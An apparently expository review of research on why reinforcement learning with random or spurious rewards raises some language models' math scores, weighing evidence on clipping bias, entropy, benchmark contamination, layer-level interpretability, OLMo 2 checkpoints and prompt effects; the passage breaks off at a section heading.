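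The GRPO runs went in opposite directions, which suggests that this bias doesn't reliably raise mathematics scores. According to Chen and colleagues, these runs used a learning rate one fifth as high as in the original experiments, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, a quarter of what the model can handle. A model drifts less at a lower learning rate, so the flat curves for RLOO and REBEL might not stay flat at the original rate.

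Chen and colleagues say that critics also blame evaluation artifacts. Chandak and colleagues, who found the reported starting scores too low, go further and argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

### Entropy falls, but that is not enough

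Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. It is low when the model nearly always writes the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fall steadily with clipping and rise without it. The fall is consistent with the results of Shao and colleagues, who saw token probabilities rise with clipping.

The rise without clipping is surprising at first, because the average update is zero. Petrenko and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, entropy changes only if advantages correlate with the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Random rewards make that correlation zero. Any change has to come from smaller, second-order effects, which Chen and colleagues calculate for answers one token long:

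$$E[\Delta H] \approx -c\,\eta^2\,\Phi$$

Here H is the entropy, η is the step size, c is a positive number that depends on the group size, and Φ depends on how lopsided the model's probabilities are. With only two possible answers, of probabilities β and 1 − β,

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Entropy falls on average when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises on average outside that range. For example, suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, and a random update shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction. The probability becomes either 0.981 or 0.875, and the entropy goes from 0.20 to either 0.09 or 0.38, an average of 0.24. At a probability of 0.5, entropy is already at its maximum, so it can only fall.

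Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for 500 of the training problems, from 64 answers to each. It was negative for 358, which fits the rise in entropy during training without clipping. Their formula for training with clipping has an extra term, which lowers entropy.

Clipping may help by making the model more decisive, but lower entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a higher score. Concentrating on the most likely answers helps only if those answers are mostly right. Other researchers have raised scores by training directly for low entropy. But when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME problems, which are harder, entropy fell and the score fluctuated without much improvement. In one example, the model settled on a low-entropy policy that was worse than the one it started with. Without clipping, some runs on these problems improved and others got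 worse, and at least one improved while its entropy rose.

### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose that what decides the outcome is the model's strength on the training problems. Their argument measures how much of the useful signal a coin flip destroys. Suppose that n of a group's G answers are correct. With correct rewards, and before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages of the correct answers add up to n(G − n)/G. With coin flips, that sum averages zero. The difference between the two, which they call damage, has these values:

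$$E[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{damage}) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are and 0.94 when 15 are. The variance falls in proportion, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.23. They also prove that, once more than half the answers are correct, a shrinking share of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones. In their view, this explains why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards and are more likely to improve.

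The formula explains the smoothness better than the improvement. The average damage equals the entire useful signal, so a coin flip always destroys all of it, and a strong model loses little only because it had little left to learn. The formula is also symmetric, so a group with 1 correct answer has the same damage as a group with 15, yet nobody expects the weakest models to do well on random rewards. And since the advantages of correct answers still average zero, some other mechanism is needed to explain why the score rises.

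The experiments offer some support for a link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, improved on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Around step 150 the gradients exploded and the score collapsed. With clipping, the score also rose but did not collapse. QwQ-32B improved steadily at first on the AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it had improved in the runs of Shao and colleagues.

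These results show that gains from random rewards are not confined to the Qwen2.5-Math models. They are weaker evidence about other model families, because QwQ-32B is also a Qwen model and the distilled Llama is the only example from outside Qwen. The Llama model's answers were also limited to 8,192 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that, so part of the gain could come from shorter answers that finish within the limit.

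Chen and colleagues also use the distilled model to argue that leaked test questions can't explain the gains. But they describe Llama as free of contamination in one place and write elsewhere that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

*Mirage or Method?*, a NeurIPS paper, finds in experiments on various models and tasks that surprising results, such as those with spurious rewards, depend on how well the model could already do the task, measured by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Prior ability alone is unlikely to explain these results, however, since experiments that train different models on identical rollouts count against that explanation.

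### How far the dispute is settled

All three teams accept that random rewards give a zero average update without clipping, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. The direction of the clipping bias is also fairly well established, since the derivation, the two-option experiment, and separate teams' measurements of token probability and entropy all support it.

It is still unclear how that bias affects the score, although Shao and colleagues now present clipping as the explanation. Their runs without clipping sometimes reached high scores, and those of Chen and colleagues often did, so clipping is not necessary for a gain on this model. It might still make a gain more likely, but there are too few published runs to tell. For example, all six runs with clipping might improve, and only three of six without it. A split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if clipping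 made no difference.

A larger experiment could settle this by using the same prompt, number of updates and numerical precision in both conditions, with dozens of seeds in each. It would also need to test other starting prompts. Successful runs in both teams' experiments end at around 70%, close to the 68.8% that the untrained model scores when its prompt contains placeholder text. This suggests that the official prompt makes the model perform poorly and that many different disturbances can reverse the effect, whether they come from clipping or from chance. If so, looking for a single mechanism in the algorithm may be a mistake, and it would be more important to find out what the model had already learned that made 70% so easy to reach.

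When random rewards are used as a control, the variation between seeds matters more than its cause. A single random-reward run can end far above or far below the average, so the same run trained on real rewards can look either worthless or impressive by comparison.

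## Leaked test questions as an explanation

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test questions during pretraining. MATH-500 is older than the model, and its problems are on the web with full solutions. If the pretraining text included them, random rewards could raise the model's score by making it more likely to give answers it had already seen, without teaching it any mathematics.

The main case for this explanation comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper that a team mostly from Fudan University released in July 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026. The team compared leaked questions with another explanation, that Qwen models are strong enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy training. Mathematical strength should also help on new problems, where a leak cannot.

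### Completing half a question

The Fudan team looked for leaks by cutting off each test problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and having the model continue with the most probable token at each step. One measure was how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly. In one example, the models received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors.

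These are the percentages of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing can't explain the MATH-500 figure, because the same models completed none of the 2025 problems, which appeared after their release, when given the first 60% of the text. With 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, so short endings can sometimes be guessed.

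The team also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same conditions. Its instruction-tuned version, a fairer comparison, solved 43.6% of the complete problems and still got 15.0% right from the first 60%, so part of a problem is sometimes enough to find the answer.

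The AIME counts are small, but they are hard to dismiss as evidence of leaked questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 2024 problems correctly whether it was given the whole text or only 80%, 60% or 40% of it. On the 2025 problems, it answered five correctly with the whole text, one with 80% and none with less.

I take all this as close to conclusive evidence that MATH-500 questions were in the model's training data, but much weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains from random rewards. A model can reproduce a question and still have to work out the answer, and the questions it has memorized may be the ones it already got right before the extra training. A direct check would divide MATH-500 into problems whose text the model can complete and problems whose text it can't, then compare the gains from random rewards in each group. The Fudan team does not report that comparison.

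A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions, either. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of them, but the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. Post-training presumably left most of the stored text in place and made the model less likely to reproduce it.

### The prompt template and the starting score

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had so many of the answers stored, a starting score of 49.4% is surprisingly low. Part of the reason is the chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks a question as a user's message. Base models do not meet this template in pretraining, whereas instruction-tuned models train on it. The Fudan team measured MATH-500 accuracy with and without it:

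| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The template lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.6 points but barely lowers the scores of the two instruction-tuned models. Without the template, the untrained model scores slightly above the 70.8% it reached in Shao and colleagues' experiment after training with coin-flip rewards, and about six points below the 78.5% it reached with correct rewards. These figures come from two teams' evaluations, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful, but they are consistent with the untrained model's high score with placeholder text.

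Most of the apparent gain from random rewards thus looks like recovery from a bad prompt template. The model could be recovering its recall of leaked answers, its habit of writing code, or ordinary competence that the template had disrupted.

The template reduced accuracy on complete MATH-500 problems by less than a third, but on problems cut off at 60% it reduced accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%. The larger drop on truncated problems could mean that the template suppresses recall in particular, but it could also come from the change in format. A model is more likely to reply to half a question as it stands when it receives it as a user's message, and more likely to finish the sentence when it receives the same words as plain text.

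### Arithmetic that nobody has published

To test random rewards without any possible leak, the Fudan team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, and called the result RandomCalculation. The program starts from the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes that it can form from them. To make a problem with a given number of steps, it takes two shorter expressions, joins them with a random choice of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and randomly swaps their order. One five-step problem is

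$$18^2 \Big/ \frac{34}{8} + \frac{89}{4} - \frac{49}{9}\cdot\frac{56}{4} + 62^2 \approx 3866.263$$

The set has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. A chance match with the pretraining text is very unlikely, because even without fractions there are about 300 building blocks, and six of them joined by five operators can form more than 10¹⁷ expressions.

The answers often have many decimals, so a reward only for exact matches would almost never reach the model. The team therefore used a graded reward for correctness, where a is the model's answer, b is the true one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

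$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},\,1\right)$$

For the problem above, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and an answer of 3,900 still earns about 0.50.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. Only the correct reward produced steady improvement, taking the model past its best of 16 attempts before this training. Coin-flip rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which were even smaller on the ten-step problems. Rewarding a common wrong answer had much the same effect. Rewarding every answer except the correct one made performance collapse quickly. The team attributes the small gains under spurious rewards to the model learning the answer format.

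Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, but it never passed its own best-of-16 baseline, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting score. So Qwen seems stronger at this kind of mathematics. The team concludes that this strength does not explain why random rewards work on MATH-500, since Qwen does not reliably improve with them on clean problems.

I think the experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because removing the leak changed several other things. In the MATH-500 runs, the model trained on varied competition problems and was tested on similar ones. In the new runs, the training and test problems were all bare arithmetic. Clay and colleagues found that the choice of training prompts alone can determine whether random rewards help, so the arithmetic prompts might have caused the failure. Training on the original competition problems with random rewards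 and then testing on RandomCalculation would have separated the two explanations.

RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in difficulty. Its long calculations with awkward decimals are hard for a model that can't run code, so a model may be strong on MATH-500 and weak on RandomCalculation. The result also doesn't distinguish a leak from the code-writing habit that Shao and colleagues proposed, because both explanations predict a gain on MATH-500 and little or none on RandomCalculation. Writing out a short program may help a model organize its solution to a word problem, but it won't help much when the only difficulty is the arithmetic.

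The comparison shows that random rewards did not make this model better at mathematics in general. Random rewards also produced no clear gains on the AIME 2025 problems, which supports this conclusion.

As further evidence of recall, the team measured how much the word sequences in each model's answers before and after training overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on five-step arithmetic, which the team reads as a sign that the model retrieves stored text on MATH-500. But the gap was nearly as large after training on correct rewards (0.56 and 0.23), so it probably has more to do with the problems than with the reward.

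The Fudan team treats a leak and the clipping mechanism as parts of the same explanation. In its account, clipping favors tokens that are already likely, and these include the tokens of leaked answers. Training with random rewards would therefore bring out the leaked answers.

### Perplexity before and after

If training on spurious rewards helps a model recall answers, this should leave a visible trace inside the model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using Llama3.1-8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B for comparison.

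They began with perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a given text. For an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T to a problem X, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The team measured perplexity before training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards.

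On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell steadily while the perplexity of the full text rose. Yan and colleagues call this the Perplexity Paradox and read it as a sign that forming a shortcut from problems to memorized answers weakened the model's general command of language. In Llama and OLMo 2, both kinds of perplexity rose. On LiveMathBench, which is too recent to have leaked, both stayed high in the Qwen model.

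The pattern seems less paradoxical to me than its name suggests. A model that gets more answers right will usually assign higher probability to the right answers, whether it remembers them or works them out. And GRPO trains a model on its own answers, never on predicting the text of the problems, so it would be unsurprising if the model got somewhat worse at predicting that text under any reward.

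Yan and colleagues repeated the partial-prompt test after training, on the MATH-500 problems that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model's continuations overlapped more with the missing part of the problem than they had before training. This result is harder to explain without recall, because getting better at mathematics would not help a model reproduce the missing words of a question. On LiveMathBench, the same test showed no clear improvement.

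### Layers 18 to 20

Yan and colleagues wanted to know where in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 28 layers the recall takes place. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each position. Many researchers regard the feed-forward blocks as a store of facts.

They treated every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, and compared them with "stable" problems that the model got right both times. This assumption affects most of what follows. A problem can also go from wrong to right by chance, or because the model now reasons better or formats its answer properly.

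Yan and colleagues first used activation patching. They copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Patching the feed-forward blocks recovered more than patching attention. Recovery stayed high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped abruptly at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall, and call them the Functional Anchor. They call the layers from 21 on Structural Adapters because, in their view, these layers have reorganized to accommodate the signal.

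The patching curve alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, since earlier layers recovered nearly as much. The team also relies on other measurements. In a model of how activations change from layer to layer, wrong-to-right and stable problems diverge most strongly at layers 18 to 20, and a probe distinguished the two groups best at layer 20. But the wrong-to-right problems are also harder, since the untrained model failed them, so the probe might be detecting difficulty rather than memorization.

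For the later layers, the team replaced parts of the feed-forward blocks with averaged weights and measured how much the output changed. Replacing two of the three weight matrices had the largest effect at layers 21 and 22, whereas in Llama and OLMo 2 the effect kept rising through the network. As described, this test measures how much the trained model relies on a matrix. Showing that training reorganized these layers would require the same measurement on the untrained model.

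Llama showed almost no recovery in the patching test, and Yan and colleagues take this to confirm that the pattern comes from leaked data. However, spurious training had barely improved Llama, so there was little improvement for a patch to carry over. A better comparison would be a model that gains from training but has no leak. Qwen3-8B shows signs of a leak and gained substantially from incorrect rewards, yet its patching curve looked like Llama's. The team attributes this to weaker recall in Qwen3-8B, whose later layers did show a similar peak.

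One worked example traces an answer through the network's layers for a problem that asks for a + b when the solution to −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is a < x < b. In a successful attempt, the correct answer, 4, begins to emerge at layer 19, fades at layers 21 and 22, and becomes dominant at layer 23. In a failed attempt, layers 23 to 25 still push toward 4, but the signal at layer 19 is weaker and the model answers 3. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a stored answer that the model sometimes fails to retrieve. But in the successful attempt, the model has just written that a is −1 and b is 5, so it only has to add them. In the failed attempt, 4 already appears in the working as the upper bound on x − 1. The example would be more convincing if the model could not get the answer from its context.

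### Resetting layers and scaling neurons

Experiments that change the model are stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues put the untrained weights back into selected layers of the trained model and measured accuracy on the wrong-to-right problems:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
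| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained except for layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |
| Untrained except for layers 18–20 | not given | 42% |
| Untrained except for layers 18–22 | not given | 46% |

In the first row, the untrained model gets 78% of the selected MATH-500 problems right, even though the team selected them because the model had got them wrong. Random sampling or a different prompt might be the reason. Either way, training accounts for 20 points on this set, and resetting layers 18 to 20 removes 12 of them. Accuracy on stable problems hardly changed.

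So these layers matter for the gain, but they don't produce it by themselves. With only layers 18 to 22 trained, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, below the untrained model's 50%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is partly spread over the network. They don't list a reset of three other layers, which would show whether layers 18 to 20 are special or any three-layer reset does similar damage.

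MinervaMath is also an odd choice for a leaked test. The team picked it because its score rose sharply, but in the Fudan team's test Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems, hardly more than Llama. If layers 18 to 20 account for the gain on a test with so little sign of leaking, they may account for many kinds of improvement, not just recall.

In the last set of experiments, the team scaled the activity of individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks by a factor between 0 and 3. For each layer, they selected the ten neurons that were most active and whose output most favored the tokens of the correct answer. At layer 18, turning these neurons down lowered accuracy on the leaked sets by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. Scaling had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

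These effects are small, and a sweep over all 28 layers gives a sense of how noisy the measurements are. Accuracy in the sweep changes in steps of 2.5 points, which would be consistent with a sample of 40 problems. At layer 12, which has no role in the proposed circuit, accuracy ranges from 40% to 57.5% depending on the factor.

The most vivid case is a problem about an infinite sum of Fibonacci fractions, whose correct value is 2. With the neurons' activity tripled, the model writes a program and lists the partial sums it expects, which pass 2 at the sixth term and reach 2.519. It then concludes that the sum approaches 2. This answer contradicts the model's own working, so it must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from memory, or from the intervention itself, because the team had chosen neurons that favor the correct answer.

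Yan and colleagues also built a selective version that turns neurons down only when a probe at layer 19 flags a problem as probably leaked. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that went from wrong to right, but only 3 of 330 across four newer tests. The intervention made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. This is good evidence that some of the gain depends on these neurons, and that the dependence is rare on recent problems. But 60 of the 79 flagged answers stayed right, so the neurons can't account for most of the gain.

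### No checkpoint with correct rewards

All of these measurements come from models trained on spurious rewards. The perplexity curves and the score comparisons with Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 use incorrect rewards, which carry some information about correctness. Yan and colleagues do not specify which kind of spurious reward they used for the patching, reset and scaling experiments. They report no perplexity curve, patching result or reset for a model trained on correct rewards.

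Showing that the circuit is specific to spurious training requires a comparison with the same model trained on correct rewards. Correct rewards raise its MATH-500 score even more, and they too might work partly through layers 18 to 20. If the same resets removed the same share of that gain, the circuit would be how this model improves on this test under any reward. If they removed much less, the result would support the claim that spurious rewards activate a separate shortcut. The experiment needs only one more checkpoint and the team's existing methods.

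Yan and colleagues mention correct rewards once, in a result that fits poorly with their leak explanation. On LiveMathBench, spurious training raised accuracy slightly, and the same problems improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. The team suggests that all three rewards improved the answer format or brought out latent ability. At least a small part of the gain therefore doesn't depend on leaked questions, and correct and random rewards can have overlapping effects on individual problems.

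### Is the training data clean?

Chen and colleagues attribute gains from random rewards to the model's strength on the training problems. They object to the leakage explanation because, they say, their training data are clean. They trained on DeepScaleR, which draws on AMC, AIME and two other collections, and the Qwen2.5-Math technical report lists none of these by name among its sources.

This doesn't answer the main objection, which is about leaked test questions. Training with random rewards could make a model more likely to recall MATH-500 answers even if the training problems were new to it. Chen and colleagues accept that MATH-500 may have leaked, and note that the Qwen report acknowledges a close similarity between MATH's training and test sets.

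The claim about the training data is also doubtful, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably already been trained on some of the problems in DeepScaleR. The list of Qwen sources includes NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 competition problems with solutions, and the Fudan team cites the same collection for its AMC and AIME problems. The model could also complete 42% of the AMC problems from the first 60% of their text.

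A more serious objection is that random rewards can also help on newly generated problems, as Mao and colleagues found with arithmetic word problems and some checkpoints of OLMo 2. They concede that problems generated from templates could still appear in a large training corpus. But they distinguish remembering an answer from remembering a method. A model that applies a familiar procedure to new numbers is generalizing, even if it has seen thousands of similar problems. On this view, leaked questions could explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 without being the general reason why some models improve under random rewards and others don't.

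## The same random rewards on different starting models and prompts

Random rewards raise some models' scores and lower others', so the reward alone can't explain the changes. Two teams kept the rewards random and changed other parts of the run. Mao and colleagues changed the starting model, using checkpoints from OLMo 2's training, and then changed the prompts. Clay and colleagues compared small sets of mathematics prompts with large mixed ones.

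### One model at 37 points in its training

OLMo 2 7B trained first on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and then on a curated mixture that included school arithmetic. Developers call the second phase mid-training. Mao and colleagues took 25 checkpoints from the first phase and 12 from the second.

They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 of them for testing. A run made 500 GRPO updates, each on four answers to one of the other problems. Every checkpoint went through four runs with correct rewards and eight with coin flips. Three checkpoints illustrate the pattern:

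| Checkpoint | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early mid-training (5 billion more) | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

The gain of 26.8 points came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%.

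Mao and colleagues call the three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). In the dormant stage, they argue, the model lacks the knowledge that the task needs. In the receptive stage, it has the knowledge but needs correct rewards to use it. In the autodidactic stage, during mid-training, it can sometimes do so without correct rewards. Checkpoints with the same score can differ widely in how much training improves them. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%, but correct rewards raised the first to an average of 5.3% and the second to 31.1%.

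The dormant stage may partly reflect how rarely such a weak model earns a reward. If it solves 0.5% of problems, only about 2% of groups of four contain a right answer, so about 10 of the 500 updates carry any signal from correct rewards. Clay and colleagues had the same problem when they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it 3.5% of the time, learned it almost perfectly, while Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%.

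The checkpoint from the end of pretraining has a misleadingly low starting score of 2.5%. The model often answers the problem and then writes another one, and the grading program can pick up a number from the second problem. When grading stops at the next "Question:", the checkpoint scores 41.5%. The runs with correct rewards ended at 82.0% on average, so about half of the 79.5-point gain could come from learning to stop after answering the problem.

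### Twelve checkpoints from mid-training

The early mid-training checkpoint in the table above is not typical of its phase. These are the results of random rewards at all twelve mid-training checkpoints, with the mean changes calculated from the published scores of individual runs:

| Billions of tokens into mid-training | Starting score | Mean change in points | Best of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
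| 5 | 13.5% | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| 9 | 19.0% | +3.6 | 78.0% |
| 13 | 19.0% | −11.8 | 20.0% |
| 17 | 19.5% | −8.3 | 28.5% |
| 21 | 26.0% | +13.3 | 89.5% |
| 26 | 23.5% | −8.8 | 32.5% |
| 30 | 15.5% | +1.0 | 51.5% |
| 34 | 14.5% | +9.4 | 40.5% |
| 38 | 21.0% | +1.5 | 82.0% |
| 42 | 11.5% | +20.4 | 81.5% |
| 47 | 18.5% | +3.4 | 67.5% |
| 50 | 20.5% | −6.7 | 23.5% |

Random rewards raised the score by an average of 3.7 points across all twelve checkpoints, slightly less than the 4.3-point gain at the end of pretraining. Correct rewards raised it by about 76 points on average at the same checkpoints. Of the 96 runs with random rewards, 56 ended below their starting score and 27 ended at 5% or lower.

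The spread of results clearly grows in mid-training. Fifteen of the 96 mid-training runs ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% and then fell below it. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards for 50 steps and coin flips for the remaining 450. One of the five runs was at 90.5% at step 100 and ended at 3.0%, so random updates can also undo what a model learned from correct rewards.

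Other models go through the stages in a similar order, but at different times. Random rewards raised the accuracy of a late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B from 30.0% to an average of 47.7%, but the checkpoints at the end of pretraining and early in mid-training lost accuracy on average. At the last checkpoint tested, SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model from another developer, improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones.

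### Choosing the best run brings the answers back in

The theorem of Mao and colleagues, that coin-flip rewards carry no information about correctness, holds only if the answer key plays no other part in the procedure. But many of the paper's charts and headline figures report the best of several runs, and picking the best requires the key. Mao and colleagues derive a limit on what this choice can reveal. If V is the answer key and M the model selected from N finished runs, then

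$$I(V; M) \le \log_2 N$$

Choosing one of eight runs reveals at most three bits of information. This doesn't limit how much the score can improve, because a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

Only 16% of the mid-training runs ended at 50% or higher, but 7 of the 12 checkpoints had at least one such run. The contrast is sharper on a second task, in which the model looks up facts about invented people in the prompt. At the first mid-training checkpoint, the best of eight runs with random rewards scored 81.0%, while the average fell from 55.0% to 18.2%. Random rewards lowered the average on this task at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, although a chart of the best runs gives the impression of growing ability.

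Mao and colleagues measure random-reward training by its average over runs, and the theorem supports those averages. Even the averages reflect some selection, because an earlier search of 1,224 runs informed the learning rate and another setting. The best run instead shows whether random updates can reach good weights. Gan and Isola tested much the same thing by adding noise to models and keeping the best results, but selection was an explicit part of their method.

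The high scores also depend on lenient grading. The prompt asks for the final answer on its own line after four hash marks. When the team required that line, all 15 runs that had ended at 50% or higher fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. One high-scoring model from a later experiment correctly worked out that a customer gets $60 in change but left out the hash marks. Such answers are right, so the improvement is real, but it can't come from learning the requested format.

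### Identical answers and rewards for two models

Chen and colleagues attribute gains from random rewards to model strength, since a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers that a coin flip could reward. Mao and colleagues tested whether the answers are all that matters. They took the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one, had each write a set of answers, and trained both models on both sets. Within each comparison, the two models received exactly the same answers and the same coin flips. Each combination had 16 runs:

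| Model that wrote the answers | Model that trained on them | Starting score | Mean gain | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% | 0 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% | 3 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% | 2 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% | 6 |

The mid-training model gained more than the other model from either set of answers, and both models gained more from the answers the mid-training model had written. So the quality of the answers may matter, but it can't explain why the two models respond differently to the same answers.

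The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. One run that reached 80.0% accounts for most of the 4.5-point gain in the second row, and the other 15 runs gained 0.4 points on average. Only one of the six planned tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In that test, on the pretraining model's answers, the mid-training model's score moved further in either direction, by 13.6 points on average compared with 1.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the starting model affects how much the score moves than that it affects how much the score improves.

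A different grading rule also reverses which model starts out stronger. If grading stops at an invented question, the pretraining model starts at 41.5% and the mid-training model at 14.5%. Training on random rewards then lowers the pretraining model to 21–29% and raises the mid-training model to 38–39%, depending on who wrote the answers. By this measure, the pretraining model does respond to random rewards, and the model that started out weaker is the one that improves.

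### Prompts made of random tokens

To study the prompts, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint with coin-flip rewards on five kinds of text. Only the first four in the table came with an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. The test always used real arithmetic problems with this instruction, and the checkpoint scored 20.5% on it before training.

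| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

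Real arithmetic problems produced the lowest average and the most collapses. Large gains also occurred when the "problem" was gibberish, as long as the instruction came with it. Without the instruction, every score measured during training stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The two random-token conditions again differed most clearly in how much the score moved. It changed by more than 10 points in 16 of 32 runs with the instruction and in none without it. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none without it did, but that difference could easily be chance, and the average score with the instruction was below the starting score. Update size is unlikely to explain why the scores moved more with the instruction, since by one measure the adapters grew slightly more without it (2.3 against 2.1).

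Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. Its final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with random tokens and the instruction, but stayed between 43% and 51% without the instruction. One Llama 3.1 8B run rose from 25.5% to 64%, but the model's average fell in both conditions.

How can the prompts matter if the reward ignores them? The average unclipped update is zero for every prompt, but individual updates still move the weights in directions that depend on the answers the model writes. Let f be a smooth measure of the model's behavior, η the step size and C the covariance matrix of the random updates. Mao and colleagues show that, to a second-order approximation,

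$$E[\Delta f] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 f \; C\right)$$

where ∇²f is the curvature of f. Different prompts elicit different answers and so change C. A different starting model changes both C and the curvature. The result can be positive or negative, which fits the mixture of gains and collapses but doesn't predict which prompts will help.

The team interprets the instruction as a cue for what kind of task the model should practice. The result may also have arisen because every test prompt contained the same instruction, which made changes learned in its presence more likely to show up in the test. Testing the trained models with a differently worded instruction would help to distinguish these explanations. The random tokens also differed between the conditions, because the one without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer".

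### Narrow and broad prompt sets

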